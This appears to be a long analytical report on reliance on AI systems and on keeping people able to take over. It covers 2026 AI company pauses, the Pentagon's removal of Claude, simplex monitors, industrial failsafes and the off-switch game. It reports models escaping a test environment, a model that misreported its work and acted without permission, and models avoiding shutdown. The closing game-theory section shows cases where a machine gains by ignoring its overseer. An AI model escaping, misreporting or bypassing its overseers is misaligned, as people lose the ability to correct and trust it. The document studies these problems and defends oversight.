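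Shareholders could dismiss managers who lost control of a company, provided they found out. They could also remain rich if AI did all the work, which would give them some influence. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership is enough. They cite England's landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

Voters could demand taxes, limits or a shutdown, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that solving one problem this way can worsen another. If a government taxes AI companies and gives the money to people who have lost their jobs, those people have enough to live on, but they now depend on a government that no longer needs them. The companies can also spend their growing profits on lobbying. Democratic control could fail this way, but it won't necessarily, because voters would probably object long before they had lost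 all their influence.

Rival AI systems might expose one another. An inspection system rewarded for every fraud it uncovered would have good reason to report a plan to seize the cameras. When a reader raised this possibility, Christiano replied that such a plan would succeed only if people still could not see that it was bad after someone had pointed out the problem. He also acknowledged that this was one way his story was more pessimistic than his usual view.

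Rival systems are therefore more helpful when people can check their claims. An inspector can open a crate to confirm that a factory has shipped weapons, but it is much harder to confirm a warning that thousands of harmless-looking trades will cause a crash next year. Rivals built on the same frontier model could also miss the same fraud.

### Unilateral restraint in 2026

A policy change at Anthropic provides some evidence about whether AI companies will hold back when their competitors do not. In February 2026, the company dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor, it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This fits the payoff table quite well, because a company with a long lead loses less by stopping.

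OpenAI then paused twice without an agreement that its rivals would do the same. In July, some of its models broke out of a test environment and got into parts of OpenAI's infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (Miranda, 2026) reports that the company stopped training its most advanced models for two weeks. The pause covered *reinforcement learning*, in which a model improves by earning rewards, for models that OpenAI meant to release. *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара* (Стандарт) reports that OpenAI also said it was ready to slow down again if it could not ensure enough control.

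OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models again in September. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

OpenAI also called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). According to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), the model misreported what it had done more often than its predecessor did, started tasks without permission, and tried to use outside tools when this might have been unsafe.

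OpenAI gave up a planned product in the middle of a race, which is evidence against the claim that competition makes it impossible for one company to stop alone. But the sacrifice was smaller than it looks. A model that gives deceptive reports about its work is a worse product as well as a more dangerous one, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold it back. According to InfoCity, the September pause did not affect GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI plans to train new models from the same base.

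The two companies' behaviour is less contradictory than it seems. Anthropic's old pledge would have bound it in every case, even if pausing meant losing its place in the industry, whereas OpenAI only had to decide whether to pause in the cases that arose. OpenAI's decisions show that a company will accept a short delay after a serious scare, but they don't show that it would stop for a year while its rivals caught up.

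#### Why pausing training is easier than withdrawal

One company's managers can decide in an afternoon to pause training, and nobody outside the company depends on a model that is still in training. OpenAI's customers could keep using its existing models during both pauses, and the company could keep charging for them. Developers also save copies of a model during training, so they can usually resume training from the last copy.

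Withdrawing an AI system can cost much more than delaying a new one, because people already rely on the system in use. Suppose a utility's AI software saves it 100,000 dollars a day, and a new version would save 110,000. If the developer delays the new version by two weeks, the utility misses out on 140,000 dollars in extra savings. If the utility withdraws the software and takes two years to rebuild its old methods, it loses 73 million dollars in savings and must also pay for extra staff. The withdrawal costs more than 500 times as much as the delay, although both might be responses to the same safety problem.

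The difference between forgoing a better AI model and removing the current one is especially large for an army at war. If a developer stops training a better targeting model, the drones at the front work as well as they did before. If the army removes the model it already uses, enemy trucks may start getting through that night. Changing supplier, as the Pentagon did when it replaced Claude, is usually easier than giving up AI because another model can take over the work.

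## What happened when the Pentagon removed Claude

The Pentagon took about seven months to stop using Claude, and American forces were fighting Iran for part of that time. Few organisations have publicly removed a frontier model that so many of their staff and suppliers relied on, so the case is unusually useful evidence of what removing one involves.

### The dispute over two uses

Many of the public facts come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out what neither side disputed. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.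 Claude was the first AI model on the military's classified networks, according to a Reuters report carried by Military Times.

Claude Gov had fewer restrictions than the commercial version. The military could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the limits and could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

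In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI service. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms.

Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a *supply chain risk*, a legal label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin pointed out that Hegseth was treating Claude as both a danger and essential to national security. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the terms on 26 February.

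### The order and the deadline

At 3.47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk, and that Anthropic would keep supplying it for no more than six months. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, a Polish article on a BBC investigation.

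News reports and court papers give several dates for the designation because it happened in stages. Hegseth announced it on 27 February and made the formal determination on 3 March. Anthropic received the letter on 4 March, and the Pentagon publicly confirmed on 5 March that it had informed the company, as Fortune (2026) reported.

The deadline also has two dates. One is 27 August, six months after Hegseth's post. The other is 1 September, the end of the 180 days that the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices in a memo on 5 March. The department confirmed on 5 October, 39 days after the first date and 34 days after the second, that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. The BBC could not establish why the department had missed the deadline.

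### Each side's reasons

The Pentagon argued that a private company should not restrict lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that federal law and Pentagon policy already barred the uses that worried Anthropic, and that people had to trust the military at some level (Michigan Public, *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic*, 2026). In a memo on 2 March, he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He later said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call them for permission whenever the military needed an exception.

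Thayer (2026) made this argument more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute. Thayer argued that a company is free to turn down the government's business, but that commanders face uncertainty if the supplier of a critical system reserves control over its lawful uses.

Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also thought AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He accepted that the Pentagon, not Anthropic, made military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

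Anthropic gave the court evidence that it could not alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it. A new version is a separate model, which the Pentagon tests before use. The government backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access installed models, but still argued that the company could secretly change a model before delivering it.

It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Replacing Claude therefore removed a supplier the Pentagon distrusted but did not make its AI any easier to understand.

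### The court cases

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. In California, Judge Lin suspended the government's orders in March, though she left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. On 27 August she ruled that the designation challenged in her court was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public.

The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the court refused in April to suspend the second designation and upheld it on 25 September. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, two of the three judges thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. They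 did not require evidence that the company had acted maliciously.

Claude's opacity had come up at the hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas worrying that the model was unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao calling it "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach".

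The Pentagon needed to win only one of the cases to keep excluding Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the second case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

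By early December there was no public sign of a settlement or a decision on the request. In October, Michael had ruled out Anthropic's return to the Pentagon, according to *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026).

### What had to be replaced

By March 2026 the Pentagon and its contractors had built a good deal around Claude, which made it harder to replace, even though rival models also take in and produce text.

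The Pentagon first needed another model that could handle classified work. In the week of the order, Elon Musk's xAI became only the second company approved for such work. On 17 March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products in use against Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

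The next problem was that prompts and workflows written for Claude might not work with a new model. A *prompt* is the written instruction a model receives, and a *workflow* is a series of automated tasks. Suppose a prompt tells Claude to list every vehicle mentioned in a report with its coordinates, and another program puts the list on a map. If the new model writes a sentence before the list or formats the coordinates differently, the mapping program may fail. Engineers therefore have to test each step again, even if the new model is better overall.

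Maven used several prompts and workflows that people had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Reuters' sources expected that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Pentagon developers also stood to lose agents they had made to sift through large amounts of data. Some staff delayed the change because they were still using Claude to create workflows, which must have added to the work of removing it.

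The military also has to certify that a system is secure before it can run on classified networks. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that this could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaced an existing one. The Pentagon removed Claude from all its systems in just over seven months. It may have hurried the process, or a new model inside an existing platform may need less checking than a new system. Some offices could also have given up Claude before their replacement was ready. The department's statement to MeriTalk that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products" would be true in any of these cases.

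Users also had to go back to doing some of Claude's tasks, such as searching large datasets, by hand in Microsoft Excel. One contractor told Reuters that the Pentagon's IT staff hated the order to remove Claude because they had finally got people comfortable with AI. The contractor also complained that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

Some of the delay was also deliberate. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to move slowly, hoping Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline. The seven months therefore reflect how much people wanted to keep Claude as well as how hard it was to remove.

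Civilian agencies moved much faster. The government's personnel office blocked Claude on the day of the order, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The health department told staff on 2 March to work out where they depended on Claude and find alternatives. Blocking a chatbot is probably much easier than replacing a model inside other software, and these agencies were not fighting a war.

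### When Maven stopped using Claude

On 10 September Michael told reporters that the move was about 90 per cent complete. He said all the work on Maven and other Palantir systems had moved "months ago" and that the rest would be finished by the end of the month, as Vincent reported.

The BBC's sources described a slower withdrawal, according to TVN24. They said the Pentagon was still using Claude for research, analysis and intelligence in the week before its October statement, and that the model was also supporting operations against Iran. They said Claude was part of Maven, where it and other language models helped identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for commanders.

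The two accounts conflict directly only if Claude was still running inside Maven after Michael said it was gone. TVN24's article dates Claude's use in Maven less precisely than its use elsewhere. Analysts could have been using Claude through other systems in late September, as part of the remaining 10 per cent. Palantir may also have moved the main version of Maven off Claude before some units had switched.

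Lauren Kahn, the automation-bias researcher and a former defence official, favoured the account in which the removal took longer. She told the BBC that Claude was hard to remove quickly because it was deeply integrated with Maven, and that the late finish showed such systems are not plug-in products. Michael was in a better position to know the official schedule, but he had a reason to present the move as a success. He also did not explain what he was counting. If 90 per cent of systems had moved, the remaining 10 per cent could have included the most important ones. Records of when each version of Maven last sent a request to Claude would show which account is right.

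It is also unclear whether the department gave up Claude completely. When asked on CNBC on 20 November whether the Pentagon was still using it, Michael said it was not being used for "war activities", supply chain work or the uses Anthropic had refused (Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). This is narrower than the October statement and does not rule out other uses. One possibility is Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding security flaws in software. Judge Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using it by April.

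### Changing supplier and giving up AI

The Pentagon kept using Claude during a war until other models could take over, and OpenAI's tools spread more widely through parts of the military as Claude left. The Pentagon did not stop using frontier models altogether, even for a trial period. The case therefore shows that it could do without Anthropic, with some delay and disruption, but not that it could do without models like Claude.

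The Pentagon removed Claude because Hegseth objected to one company's terms, so switching to a rival that accepted his terms solved the problem. Switching from Claude to ChatGPT would not have helped if analysts had found that a phrase hidden in captured documents could make any frontier model misidentify a target. The Pentagon would then have needed more analysts, older software or a slower pace of operations. The return to Excel is the only part of this case that resembles that situation.

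The Pentagon was also fortunate that the other companies did not refuse. On the day of the order, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he shared Anthropic's limits on military use, although OpenAI had agreed to allow any lawful use. If every leading company had insisted on the same two restrictions, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, try to compel a company to drop them, or do without their AI.

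Michael concluded that relying on one model had been a mistake, regardless of any dispute, and the department has since signed up several suppliers. Having several makes each one easier to replace but does not reduce the military's reliance on language models. It may well increase that reliance, since staff can use the models for more work with less fear of losing access.

The removal also left Palantir in place. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) points out that Palantir owns Maven and licenses it to the military, although taxpayers paid for its development. The Pentagon has changed suppliers for Maven before. Google left in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested, and Palantir took over its contract. But Maven was about a year old then, and replacing Palantir now would be much harder than replacing one of the language models inside its software.

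### Whether dependence on Claude was modest

The quick replacement could mean that the Pentagon never depended much on Claude. It moved most of its work off Claude in little more than six months, during a war. Ten defence start-ups backed by one investment firm began replacing Claude within days, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. If he is right, the Pentagon lost little by switching, and those who predicted a painful withdrawal were wrong.

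This reading is reasonable, at least for dependence on Anthropic. Continued use of Claude during the war is weaker evidence against this reading than it may seem, because the order allowed six months of use and staff had little reason to stop early. Use after the deadline is better evidence that Claude was hard to give up, though habit and slow paperwork could also explain it.

Users' opinions don't settle the question either. The people who told Reuters in March that Claude was better than its rivals were comparing it with older models, so they and Michael could both be right. Toh and Mullins thought it was still unclear in late October whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement.

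Better evidence would include a record of any tasks that temporarily went without a model, and the full cost of the move, including Palantir's rebuilding work, security certification and staff time. The Pentagon would also need to compare how quickly and accurately people do the same work with Claude, with its replacement and without a language model.

Suppose an intelligence office writes 100 reports a day. Each report takes 30 minutes with Claude, 35 minutes with its replacement and three hours without either. The office needs about 6 analysts working eight-hour days with Claude, 7 with the replacement and 38 with no model. It depends very little on Anthropic, because switching to the replacement takes only one more analyst. But it depends heavily on language models, unless it can call on 31 more analysts or its commanders can manage with far fewer reports.

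If the reports took only 45 minutes without a model, the office would need about 9 analysts and could probably give up language models altogether. The switch from Claude to ChatGPT would look the same in both cases. Accuracy could also change the result, because the slower method may be better if the faster one misses more errors.

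## Equipment and procedures that let people take over

An intelligence office that loses its language model can write fewer reports while its analysts find another way to work, but operators at a chemical plant may have only minutes to respond if their AI controller starts making mistakes. Cutting the power could cause the accident they are trying to prevent, so engineers have to decide beforehand what the plant will do without the controller.

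### Safe states

A *safe state* is a condition in which a process can remain without doing harm while people work out what to do next. An electric saw is safe when it is off, but many chemical reactors are not, because the reaction inside them gives off heat. A power cut stops the cooling pump and the stirrer but not the reaction, which speeds up as it gets hotter and can burst the vessel. At Japan's Fukushima nuclear power station in 2011, the reactors shut down automatically when an earthquake struck, but their fuel went on producing heat, and three reactors melted down after a tsunami knocked out the power for cooling.

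A chemical reactor of this kind is safe when ingredients have stopped going in, coolant is still flowing and excess pressure can escape. Engineers can arrange much of this without software. If the power fails, one spring closes the feed valve, another opens the cooling valve, and water runs down from a tank above the reactor.

Switching off a power grid is unsafe because a blackout stops water pumps and traffic lights. Restarting the grid is also slow, because most power stations need outside electricity to start. The safe state is a smaller grid in which supply still matches demand. Automatic relays disconnect some customers so that the rest keep their supply.

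An aircraft in flight is safe only while a person or machine is flying it. NASA required the Space Shuttle's electronics to remain fully able to carry out the mission after any one failure and to land on a runway after any two. According to *Top-Level Design Drivers/Requirements*, an account of that system, a reduced backup could not have brought the Shuttle home, so the designers installed several independent sets of equipment that could each do the whole job. Because the four main computers ran the same software, one bug could have stopped them all, so NASA added a fifth computer with software written by a separate team.

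### The simplex architecture

The Shuttle's approach is expensive because every set of equipment has to do everything. A cheaper one works when a simple controller can keep the process safe, even if it does nothing else well. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described it in a 2001 article called "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", and engineers know it as the *simplex architecture*. It has a complex controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that decides which of them is in charge:

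1. The complex controller, which could be an AI model, reads the sensors and proposes a command.
2. The monitor checks whether the command could take the process so close to a safety boundary that the simple controller could no longer bring it back.
3. If not, the command goes through, even if nobody can tell whether it is a good one.
4. If so, the monitor rejects the command and puts the simple controller in charge.
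5. The simple controller brings the process well inside the boundary, and the monitor can then let the complex controller resume.

Crenshaw's dissertation *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (2008), which Sha supervised, describes the result as a system that keeps the safety of one algorithm and gains the features of another. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) applies the idea to AI by separating capability from authority. The AI proposes actions, but its power to affect the machinery depends on the monitor.

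*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a program that sorts lists. Suppose engineers have a very fast sorting program that they cannot verify and a slow one that they can. They run the fast one, check that its list is in order, and use the slow one if the answer is wrong or late. The result is always correct and usually fast. Controlling a physical process is harder because the monitor often cannot determine whether a command is correct. But it only needs to check that the process will still be recoverable afterwards.

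Sha's real example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight software is complicated, but its secondary controller uses methods that Boeing developed for the 747, which had been flying for more than 25 years. The normal software is supposed to keep the plane within the conditions that the older methods can handle. This backup would be of little use if both controllers lost power together. *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers* (Yeh, 1998) describes triple redundancy in the plane's computing, electrical power, hydraulics and communications.

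*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on a neural network that balanced a pole on a rotating arm. The pole falls within moments if nothing controls it, so switching the network off would not have been enough. Every 2 milliseconds, a monitor calculated how unstable the pole was, on a scale from 0 for perfect balance to 1 for the most instability the simple controller could be expected to correct. When the researchers pushed the pole hard, the network made it less stable and the monitor switched to the simple controller. The network could regain control only when the score fell below 0.1, which kept the system from constantly switching between the two controllers. The monitor would also have switched to the simple controller if the network's outputs had arrived late.

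Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a single bad command could carry the pole past the point of recovery between checks, so the monitor should predict the pole's next position. They left out this prediction because computing time was short and the problem never arose in their tests. They also acknowledge that the limit of recovery was an estimate. They varied the physical details of their simulation by 5 per cent and searched for points inside the limit from which the simple controller would fail. They found none, but note that this does not guarantee recovery.

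### Filling a petrol tank

Suppose an AI system decides how fast to fill a depot's petrol tanks, and one tank overflows at 6,000 cubic metres. A monitor reads the gauge once a minute, and the valve takes three minutes to close. If the pipeline can deliver at most 15 cubic metres a minute, up to 60 cubic metres can arrive between the last reading that looked safe and the moment the valve shuts. The gauge may also be wrong by 20 cubic metres. The monitor must therefore start closing the valve when the gauge shows 5,920. In general, it should act when

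*V* + *qt* + *ε* ≥ *V*(max)

where *V* is the measured volume, *q* the fastest possible inflow, *t* the time needed to stop it, *ε* the largest gauge error and *V*(max) the tank's capacity.

The AI can act freely below that level, and nobody needs to understand its decisions. The margin leaves just over 1 per cent of the tank unused. If the valve took 30 minutes to close, the margin would have to be 485 cubic metres, or about 8 per cent. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes the same trade-off more generally, noting that such switching rules are only as good as the calculations behind them and can become too cautious. A manager who wants fuller tanks has an obvious reason to reduce the margin.

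#### The Buncefield explosion

The numbers in this example are close to those of a real tank at Buncefield, an English fuel depot. The accident there involved no AI, but it shows how a monitor can fail. According to *Buncefield*, a report by British regulators (the COMAH Competent Authority), the tank's gauge stuck at 3.05 a.m. on 11 December 2005 while petrol was still flowing in.

Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006) gives the inflow as 550 cubic metres an hour and says the tank should have been full by 5.20. The gauge must therefore have stuck at around 4,800 cubic metres. The monitor in the example would have kept reading 4,800, far below its limit, and approved every command until the tank overflowed.

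The real tank had three alarms, but all of them relied on the stuck gauge. It also had a separate switch that should have closed the valves automatically. The switch needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, but the installers apparently thought the padlock was meant to prevent tampering and left it off, so testing the switch could leave it disabled. Petrol was pouring out of the roof vents by 5.37 a.m., and the vapour exploded soon after 6. More than 40 people were hurt, but nobody died.

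The gauge had been sticking occasionally since August. Even without a second gauge, staff could have caught the fault by comparing the reading with the inflow. About 92 cubic metres of petrol should have arrived every ten minutes, so a reading that did not move had to be wrong unless the petrol was going somewhere else. The gauge system could make a similar comparison and raise an alarm, but according to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, nobody seems to have set up this function correctly for the tank. HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* records that investigators later recommended a high-integrity system to prevent overfilling and a systematic way to decide how reliable it must be.

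### Where the method fails

Buncefield's alarms failed together because they shared a gauge, and a simplex system can have the same weakness. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) warns that putting the two controllers in separate boxes does not make them independent. Engineers must also check what the controllers share, including sensors, power and processors, and show that the monitor detects danger early enough. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) adds that copies of one design can share its faults, so a backup should use different algorithms or different kinds of sensor.

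Damage to the equipment can also make a verified controller unsafe. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out that a physical failure changes how the process behaves, so the original design may no longer work. A car travelling at 20 metres a second that can slow by 8 metres a second every second needs 25 metres to stop. If its brakes lose half their strength, it needs 50 metres. A monitor that still waits until the car is 25 metres from an obstacle before braking will let it hit the obstacle at about 14 metres a second (50 kilometres an hour).

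A monitor also protects only against harms that somebody has specified in advance. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most such systems for cars check for collisions and unsafe manoeuvres, but not whether the car can still complete its journey. Similarly, a monitor could keep every power line on a grid below its limit while an AI scheduler used up the reservoir water that hydroelectric stations would need in winter.

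Military targeting is even harder, because nobody has a formula for how close a list of targets is to including a civilian, the way engineers can measure how close a tank of liquid is to overflowing. The equivalent of switching to the simple controller would be to hold fire, which protects people on the ground but could get a crew killed if a real missile is coming towards it. Simplex could keep a drone inside a permitted area, but it could not check whether a truck the drone finds there is military.

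### The joint guidance of December 2025

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC applies similar ideas to whole industrial sites. It advises companies to first consider whether an established technology would do the job. If they choose AI, they should keep a failsafe and limit the AI's direct control of equipment. Where the AI rewrites control instructions, they should add points at which a person steps in, triggered by safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state. The agencies also prefer the plant to send data out to the AI system, so that the system has no permanent route into the control network.

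Companies should define safe operation and set thresholds for returning to systems without AI, for example when the AI's outputs become too inaccurate. Under the guidance, each company chooses its own numbers, which is difficult. If a model that is working properly crosses a threshold by chance in 1 per cent of hours, the plant will revert to systems without AI about 88 times a year, and staff will soon want to raise the threshold. Waiting for two bad hours in a row would cut this to about one false alarm a year if errors in successive hours were independent, but the plant would take an extra hour to respond to a real fault.

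Contracts should state when AI features can be disabled and give the operator control over this. Buyers should also ask whether a product can run on site without a constant connection to the vendor. If it can't, a company that disconnects a plant during a cyberattack could lose the AI at the same time.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows why being able to disable a feature may not be enough. Its MCAS software, which did not use AI, pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. In a conference talk, Lala (2019) called this sensor a single point of failure, although pilots could disengage the software with cutout switches. In October 2018, a Lion Air crew whose sensor was faulty used the switches and landed safely. The next day, another crew on the same plane did not use them, and all 189 people on board died. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew used the switches but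 could not turn the manual trim wheel because the plane was going too fast. Power to the electric trim later came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died. Pilots needed to recognise the fault, know about the switches and have a manual control they could move.

The agencies also want companies to plan how to bypass or replace an AI system and to include this in their safety and emergency procedures. Companies should list every AI component and everything that relies on it, and log the inputs and outputs. Staff should learn to check AI outputs with other instruments or their own senses, and know what to do if an output is wrong. For example, if the AI reports that a bearing is cool, a technician can check by holding a hand near it, which doesn't depend on software.

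All of this advice is voluntary. The document states that it does not "create policies, impose requirements, mandate actions, or override existing legal or regulatory obligations", so a company breaks no law merely by ignoring it. It also doesn't report any trial in which plants that followed the advice did better than others. The advice is sensible engineering, but it is still largely untested for AI.

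### Drills and restarts

A written plan for manual operation may be out of date, and staff may have lost the skills to carry it out. Drills reveal both problems. The nuclear power industry takes drills unusually seriously. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American regulators made operators train on simulators that reproduce their control rooms, and crews now commonly spend about one week in every five or six in training. Even two drills a year would help a grid operator considerably. If there are ten equally common kinds of failure, she would practise each one every five years, whereas on the job she would meet each one only once in 28 years.

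Drills should also be unpredictable. In 2013 Stephen Casner and two colleagues gave 18 airline pilots emergencies that they regularly practised, such as a stall. The pilots responded well when the emergency came in the usual way, but worse and much less consistently when it came unexpectedly. They had practised responding more than recognising when a response was needed. A utility that announces its drills in advance may learn little about how its operators would cope with an unexpected emergency.

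The most informative drill is to switch the AI off and do the real work without it. A utility's first live drill could last an hour on a quiet night, with staff recording how many problems the crew solved and how long each took. The results would help show how much the utility depends on the AI. But such tests carry risks. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 began during a test of the station's emergency power supply, for which operators had disabled safety systems. Crews should therefore practice in a simulator first, and someone should have the authority to stop the drill.

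In March 2019, ransomware locked the computers of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company, and forced some plants to switch to manual operation with help from retired workers. The division that makes shaped aluminium products ran at about half capacity at first. Manual operation kept much of the business going, but the attack still cost tens of millions of dollars, and the company could not count on having the same retired workers ten years later.

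Operators also need a plan for restarting. When Spain and Portugal lost power at 12.33 p.m. Spanish time on 28 April 2025, operators began restoring it using lines from France and Morocco and hydroelectric stations that can start without outside electricity. They had to reconnect the grid in pieces because adding too many customers at once could have caused another collapse. Spain's transmission grid was not fully back until about 4 a.m. the next day.

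A company should bring an AI system back in stages as well. It could first let the AI make recommendations that nobody acts on and compare them with what the operators do. Next it could let staff use the advice, and only later let the AI control equipment directly again, within narrow limits. The AI's training data may include few restarts, so its record on normal days is weak evidence of how it will perform in the first hours after a blackout.

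### The off-switch game

An advanced AI agent might be able to interfere with its own off switch. In some tests, AI models have acted to avoid shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a machine designed to serve a person would have a reason to leave the switch alone.

In one game, a robot can take an action but is unsure whether a person would want it. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

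Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting without asking is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If the robot waits for a person who always judges correctly, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, which is worth 0. Waiting is therefore worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does better by waiting for the person's decision because that decision gives it information it lacks. A switch that lightning triggered at random would not provide this benefit.

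Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.6(1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4*e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*

If *e* is 0.4, this equals 2 and waiting no longer has an advantage. If she errs more often than that, the robot does better by ignoring her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not give the child an off switch.

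The limit of 0.4 is also the robot's estimate of the chance that its action is bad. More generally, if the robot puts that chance at 50 per cent or less, it benefits from waiting for a person's decision only when the person's chance of error is lower than that. A robot that is 99 per cent sure its action is good has a reason to wait only for someone who errs less than once in 100 decisions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes a similar point about robots that are too certain of what an irrational person wants.

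#### What this means for opaque systems

People are worse at judging an opaque system's proposals because they cannot inspect its reasons. In the mammogram experiment, the least experienced radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. A person who judged the robot's proposals like this would approve 80 per cent of the good ones and 80 per cent of the bad ones. Waiting for that person's decision would be worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.8 × 10 = 1.6, less than the 2 the robot could get by acting alone.

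The robot's estimate may also be wrong, and people may be unable to tell. Suppose it estimates a 60 per cent chance that the action is good, but the true figure is 30 per cent. If the person judging the action is wrong 40 per cent of the time, the robot calculates that waiting for her decision gains nothing. At the true figure, the expected value is −4 for acting alone and −1 for waiting. Waiting would prevent most of the expected loss even with this poor judge, but the robot has no reason to wait because it is overconfident.

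Designers could make the robot less certain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies is less useful. The loss grows as the robot has more actions to choose from. A plant would soon stop using an AI system that asked permission to adjust every valve.

A machine that knows things a person does not may do better by sometimes bypassing her, even if she is perfectly rational and they want exactly the same thing. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant with a program for deleting files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which one the program suits. The wrong program crashes the old system but fails harmlessly on the new one. If the assistant always asks before running the program, the average result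 is worth 1. If it runs programs for the old system without asking and asks about the others, the average rises to 1.75.

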